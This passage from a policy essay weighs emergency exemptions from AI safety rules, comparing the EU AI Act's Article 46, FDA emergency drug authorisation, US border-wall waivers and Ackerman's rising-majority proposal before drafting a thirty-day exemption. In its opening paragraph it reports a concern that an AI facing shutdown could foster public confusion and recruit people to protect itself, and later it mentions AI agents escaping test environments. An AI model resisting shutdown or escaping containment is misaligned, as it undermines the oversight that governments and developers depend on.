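Christiano also gave a reason to keep outside sources of information during an emergency. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes his concern that if a government tried to shut down a dangerous AI system, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. The system could encourage that confusion and recruit people to help it. If the government had suspended incident reporting, it would have less evidence to convince the public.

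Other critics think even Amodei's plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock doubt that his proposals would provide anywhere near that much time.

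### Which mistake would be worse?

Supporters of racing fear permanent domination by a hostile state, while supporters of slowing down fear permanently losing control to AI. Officials who count only one of these losses will find that the error-cost premise supports the answer they already favour.

Officials also need to ask how much lifting a particular rule would change each risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting a rule would cut China's chance of gaining a decisive lead from 20 to 19 per cent but raise the chance of losing control of an AI system from 5 to 7 per cent. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, officials should keep the rule, even though a decisive Chinese lead is the more likely danger, because lifting the rule would add more risk than it removes. If they think a decisive Chinese lead would be three times as bad as losing control, they should lift it.

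People who accept these numbers could therefore still disagree about the rule, because they differ on which outcome they fear more. They are also likely to disagree about the numbers. Someone who thinks China is two years behind will expect a four-month delay to change China's chances very little, while someone who thinks it is three months behind may expect the delay to decide the race. Someone who agrees with Sacks that fears about AI are becoming a panic will expect a suspension to add little danger, while someone who agrees with Christiano will expect it to add a lot.

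A major AI accident could also cause the United States to lose its lead. IFP warns that if AI causes serious harm before the government has prepared a careful response, the public may demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. If a president lifted a safety rule to gain a month on China and an accident followed, such measures could set the United States back by much more than a month.

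## What limits would an emergency exemption need?

Lifting an AI rule is most likely to help during a large attack. Legislators could settle the terms of an exemption beforehand, while they have time to debate them. After AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

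Governments already use several kinds of exemption, and legal scholars have proposed others. The exemptions differ mainly in how much a single official can decide alone.

### Europe's early approval

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in policing, medicine and critical infrastructure. Before selling one, a supplier must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks for things such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 lets a national authority approve a system while the assessment is still under way.

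The authority needs a justified request and an exceptional reason, such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. It may approve only a specific system, within its own country and for a limited period. It must also conclude that the system meets the act's technical requirements, so the exemption lets a supplier finish proving compliance later but does not lower the standard.

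The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the approval counts as justified. If another member state objects, or the Commission thinks the approval is unlawful, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the approval is justified. If it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it.

Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without approval for urgent and exceptional reasons of public security, or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety. They must request approval during or after the use, without undue delay. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

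Suppose a rescue service uses an unapproved system to rank emergency calls during a flood. If the authority refuses approval two days later, the service must delete the rankings, but this does not help people whom the system ranked too low. Deleting the results is more useful when the harm would come later, for example if police had used a system to draw up a list of suspects.

Article 46 has had little practical use so far. It took effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so authorities have little to relax until then. The article also sets no maximum length for the "limited period".

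### Emergency authorisation of drugs

American drug regulators have much more experience of working under an exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after substantial evidence that it is safe and effective. In an emergency it can authorise an unapproved one in three steps:

1. A senior official finds that there is an emergency, or a serious potential for one, involving a threat such as a new disease or a chemical weapon.
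2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorisations.
3. The FDA examines each product. It must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than the usual one, but the FDA, the same expert agency, still applies it. As far as practicable, the FDA must also require monitoring and reporting of harmful effects and make sure patients know they may refuse.

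In April 2021, reports of harm led federal health agencies to recommend a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women had developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot, and doctors had given more than 6.8 million doses by then. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. If the government had suspended harm reports along with the approval rules, officials could easily have missed the six cases.

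The FDA has also relaxed its rules too much. In March 2020 it let companies sell COVID antibody tests without even an emergency authorisation. Some of the tests were inaccurate, and in May the FDA told the companies to apply for emergency authorisation.

The drug system is weaker on ending emergencies and on paying for harm. The health secretary's COVID declarations for drugs had no fixed end date and continued after the public health emergency ended in May 2023. Federal law protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over COVID products, with an exception for wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries could apply to a federal fund instead, but only within a year, and the fund has paid very few of them.

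### One official and every law

The US government can waive laws to build border barriers even when there is no emergency. In 1996 Congress let it waive two environmental laws for this purpose. Eight years later a fence near San Diego was still unfinished, partly because California's coastal regulator had objected under a different law. Congress responded with a far broader waiver in the REAL ID Act of 2005.

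The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Borders* quotes a law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary, in "sole discretion", considers it necessary to waive to build border barriers quickly. A waiver takes effect when the secretary publishes it. Challengers can argue only that it violates the Constitution, and they must sue within 60 days. If they lose, they can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which may decline the case.

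In October 2007 a judge stopped work in an Arizona conservation area because officials had not carried out an environmental assessment. Sixteen days later the secretary published a waiver of the law the judge had applied, and the work could resume.

The secretary announced waivers on only five occasions up to January 2017, but their use has since grown. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group suing over the barriers, counts nine waivers of procurement laws on a single day in October 2025, which together covered the whole southern border.

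The Department of Homeland Security's *Determination Pursuant to Section 102* (May 2026) shows how little a secretary has to put on record to waive laws. Secretary Markwayne Mullin found an "acute and immediate need" for barriers in part of the Big Bend region of Texas. He waived more than thirty federal laws, along with related state laws, and gave no end date. His evidence was total arrests and drug seizures from 2021 to 2025, which cannot show how many people were still crossing in 2026. In the same notice, he wrote that the department had delivered "the most secure border in history". He also described the area as running east from one point to another, although the second is about 60 miles west of the first.

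The government could reply that the statute requires only that an area have high illegal entry, and that a barrier should outlast any single surge. But nobody outside the department had to check the evidence or even the map.

Judges have disagreed about the latest waivers. Mehta (2026), in *Ariz. Judge Says Border Wall Waiver Is Not Unconstitutional*, reports that a federal judge in Arizona upheld one covering 41 miles of wall. The Texas Tribune's *Judge halts border barrier construction in Big Bend* (2026) reports that Judge Kathleen Cardone halted construction around Big Bend in October because she thought the constitutional claims were likely to succeed. She also saw comparatively little illegal entry there, according to Law360's *DHS Can't Waive Laws For Big Bend Wall, Texas Judge Says*. The Supreme Court lifted her order five weeks later by eight votes to one (García, 2026, *Supreme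 Court allows Big Bend border wall project to resume*). The government may therefore finish much of the work before any court reaches a final decision.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a way for a government to act fast after a terrorist attack without letting the emergency become permanent. The president could act alone for only a week or two, until Congress could meet and vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The first two-month renewal after that would need 60 per cent of the vote, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

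Under Ackerman's proposal, 21 of the 100 senators could end an emergency after about six months by voting against renewal. Currently, a simple majority of both houses cannot end one over the president's veto. Ackerman would also give opposition parties control of the committees that oversee the emergency and compensate innocent people whom the government detained.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a simpler plan. Emergency declarations would expire after about 20 days unless Congress approved them. Each renewal would also need Congress's approval and could last at most a year. This plan would be easier to pass, but renewals would not get harder as the emergency went on.

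In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman's critics Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected to any talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. A separate set of emergency rules can lead people to think that the ordinary limits no longer matter. This is a more serious problem for detention, Ackerman's main subject, than for an exemption from an AI testing rule, which would not change people's constitutional rights.

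Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's reforms defeat themselves. It is hard to see why a Congress too weak to restrain presidents would pass strict limits on them or enforce those limits later. Congress could also repeal the requirement for rising majorities by an ordinary vote. The objection is weaker against narrow exemptions, since Congress did write real conditions into the drug law.

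Large majorities may also be easy to find when legislators are most frightened. Six weeks after September 11, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, enough to meet even Ackerman's final threshold. In a long emergency, by contrast, a fifth of the Senate might end a measure that was still saving lives, or demand something unrelated in return for renewing it.

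### Where the designs differ

| | Article 46 | Emergency drugs | Border waiver | Ackerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A national authority, or police and rescuers in urgent cases | The health secretary, then the FDA for each product | The homeland security secretary | The president |
| What they must show | An exceptional reason, and that the system meets the requirements | Likely benefits above risks, and no adequate alternative | That the secretary thinks it necessary | Enough to persuade Congress |
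| What stays in force | The technical requirements and the assessment | Monitoring and reports of harm, where practicable | The Constitution, and any law the secretary leaves alone | Oversight by opposition parties and some court review |
| When it ends | After a "limited period" | When officials end it | No date required | Within two weeks, unless Congress renews it |
| Who can overrule it | The European Commission | The FDA | Courts, on constitutional grounds only | Congress |
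| Who pays for harm | Article 46 has no rule on this | A federal fund, in some cases | The waiver has no rule on this | The government, for innocent detainees |

The rows correspond to the premises of the wartime argument. An official who starts an exemption claims to be competent to judge the danger. A security official may understand an attack but not an AI model, so a sensible exemption process would also require the agreement of someone who tests models.

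A written record can test the claim that officials know more than their reviewers. If they do, they can write down what they know and show it to someone with a security clearance. The duties that stay in force, above all incident reporting, then supply new information.

A fixed end date makes it possible to enforce the promise that an emergency exemption is temporary. Officials can still act quickly if review starts afterward, because they don't have to wait for it.

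The Defense Production Act's liability shield leaves open who compensates the people a company harms. If the government has to pay, officials have a financial reason to take that harm seriously.

### A thirty-day exemption

Suppose Congress has made the federal review of new models compulsory, and an independent testing agency may take up to 30 days over it. Hackers are attacking hospitals, and a developer has a new model that can find and repair the flaws they are using. Congress could have written these terms in advance:

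1. The Secretary of Homeland Security may let one named model skip the wait if an attack is damaging hospitals, power or water supplies and the model is likely to reduce the damage.
2. Before signing, the secretary must write down the evidence for both claims, along with any contrary evidence from other agencies or the developer. Nobody may alter this record afterwards, but officials may add dated notes.
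3. The exemption starts at once. It lapses after 72 hours unless the head of the testing agency reads the record and agrees in writing that it meets these terms.
4. The developer may provide the model only to organisations that are defending themselves against the attack, and only through its own servers. It may not publish the weights.
5. The developer must keep its logs, protect the weights and send a short notice of any serious incident within 24 hours. The testing agency starts its review on the first day.
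6. The exemption ends after 30 days, or sooner if the attack stops or the testers find a serious flaw. Only Congress can extend it, by a simple majority for another 30 days and by 60 per cent for each 30 days after that. The secretary may not issue a second exemption for the same attack.
7. A court that can hear secret evidence receives the record on the first day, as do committee members from both parties. The court may cancel the exemption if the record does not support it. The testing agency publishes its own account within 90 days.
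8. The government compensates anyone the model harms. It can recover the money from a developer that hid a flaw or broke these terms, and that developer can also face penalties for skipping the review.

The thirty-day exemption lasts as long as the review, so the testers should have an answer by the time it ends. The last term is adapted from LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which proposes that Congress approve the government's riskiest uses of AI one at a time. Under that proposal, Congress could make an approval void if officials ignored a required safeguard.

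The first limit excludes long contests such as a technological race with China. Ackerman warned in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that treating terrorism as a war could lead to a permanent and widespread loss of rights. Treating a race as an emergency carries the same risk, because nobody can tell when a race is over.

### An honest official with the wrong facts

Suppose forty hospitals lose their computer systems on the same morning. Intelligence officers tell the secretary that an AI-run attack is responsible, and the secretary signs the exemption in good faith. The next day, engineers find that a faulty software update caused the failures and tell the testing agency. The agency refuses to agree to the exemption, which lapses on the third day. Some hospitals have run an untested model for up to three days, but the developer can switch it off and the government pays for any damage.

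The terms work less well if the attack is real and the mistake is about the model. Suppose the model repairs most networks but occasionally deletes patient records. The secretary's evidence looks sound, so the testing agency agrees. The first hospital to lose records tells the developer, which must report the loss within 24 hours, and the testers can then end the exemption. The terms limit how far the losses spread, but they cannot prevent patients at the first hospital from losing their records, perhaps permanently.

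These limits also depend on someone knowing that the official claims are wrong. In 1942 several people outside DeWitt's command knew that his were, and the duty to record contrary evidence would have given them a way to be heard. If every agency shared the secretary's mistake, the record would contain nothing to contradict it.

### An official acting in bad faith

The secretary might exaggerate a minor attack to help a friendly developer release its model before its rivals. The developer would gain little, because it could serve only organisations under attack and would have to stop after 30 days. The secretary would also have to sign a false record that testers, judges and political opponents would read the same day. Nobody could quietly replace that record a year later, the way the War Department replaced DeWitt's report.

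A dishonest secretary might instead leave evidence out. The other agencies would know what they had sent, so the terms would work better if those agencies could also send their evidence directly to the court. The secretary could also split one attack into several and sign a new exemption for each. The court would have to decide whether the attacks were separate, and judges have often been reluctant to question the executive's decisions on such matters.

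The greatest weakness is that the testing agency might not be independent. If the president could dismiss its head and appoint someone more obliging, the second signature would be a weak check, leaving the court and the opposition's committee members as the main ones. A president might also ignore the terms and tell officials not to enforce the review, as Trump did with the TikTok law. No wording can prevent that, but a developer that relied on a promise of non-enforcement would lack the legal protection of a valid exemption.

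### Too slow, or too tempting?

People who favour wide executive power could object that these terms would fail in a real crisis. AI agents might spread through thousands of networks in a few hours, and the secretary should not spend the first of those hours collecting contrary evidence. A model that ran only on the developer's servers would be useless to hospitals if the attackers had cut their internet connections. Posner's reply to Holmes also applies, since rules that officials write in advance suit events that resemble earlier ones.

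The paperwork objection is easier to answer, because the exemption starts as soon as the secretary signs. The first record could be a single page, with more evidence added before the 72 hours run out. The internet example is harder. Congress could allow the developer to install copies on secure machines inside hospitals, but another attack would expose another gap, and at some point the terms will probably forbid something useful. An official could then break the rule openly and ask for forgiveness, as Gross proposed, which would at least leave the rule in place for the next case.

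Other critics think a ready-made exemption invites use. The border waiver at first covered two environmental laws and now covers almost any law. Presidents left the clean-air exemption unused for decades before Trump applied it widely, so years of disuse don't guarantee future restraint. These critics think Congress should leave AI rules without an exemption and pass one when an attack comes. Congress can act quickly, as it did when it authorised the use of force three days after September 11.

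But legislators in that much of a hurry may approve measures they have not examined, as Congress did in March 1942. The history of the border waiver also suggests that vague conditions are much of the problem, because a secretary who need only assert that a waiver is necessary has no reason to hold back. Congress could require that compensation for AI exemptions come out of the secretary's own budget. Each new exemption would then put some of the department's money at risk, so the secretary would have a reason to refuse developers who asked without good cause.
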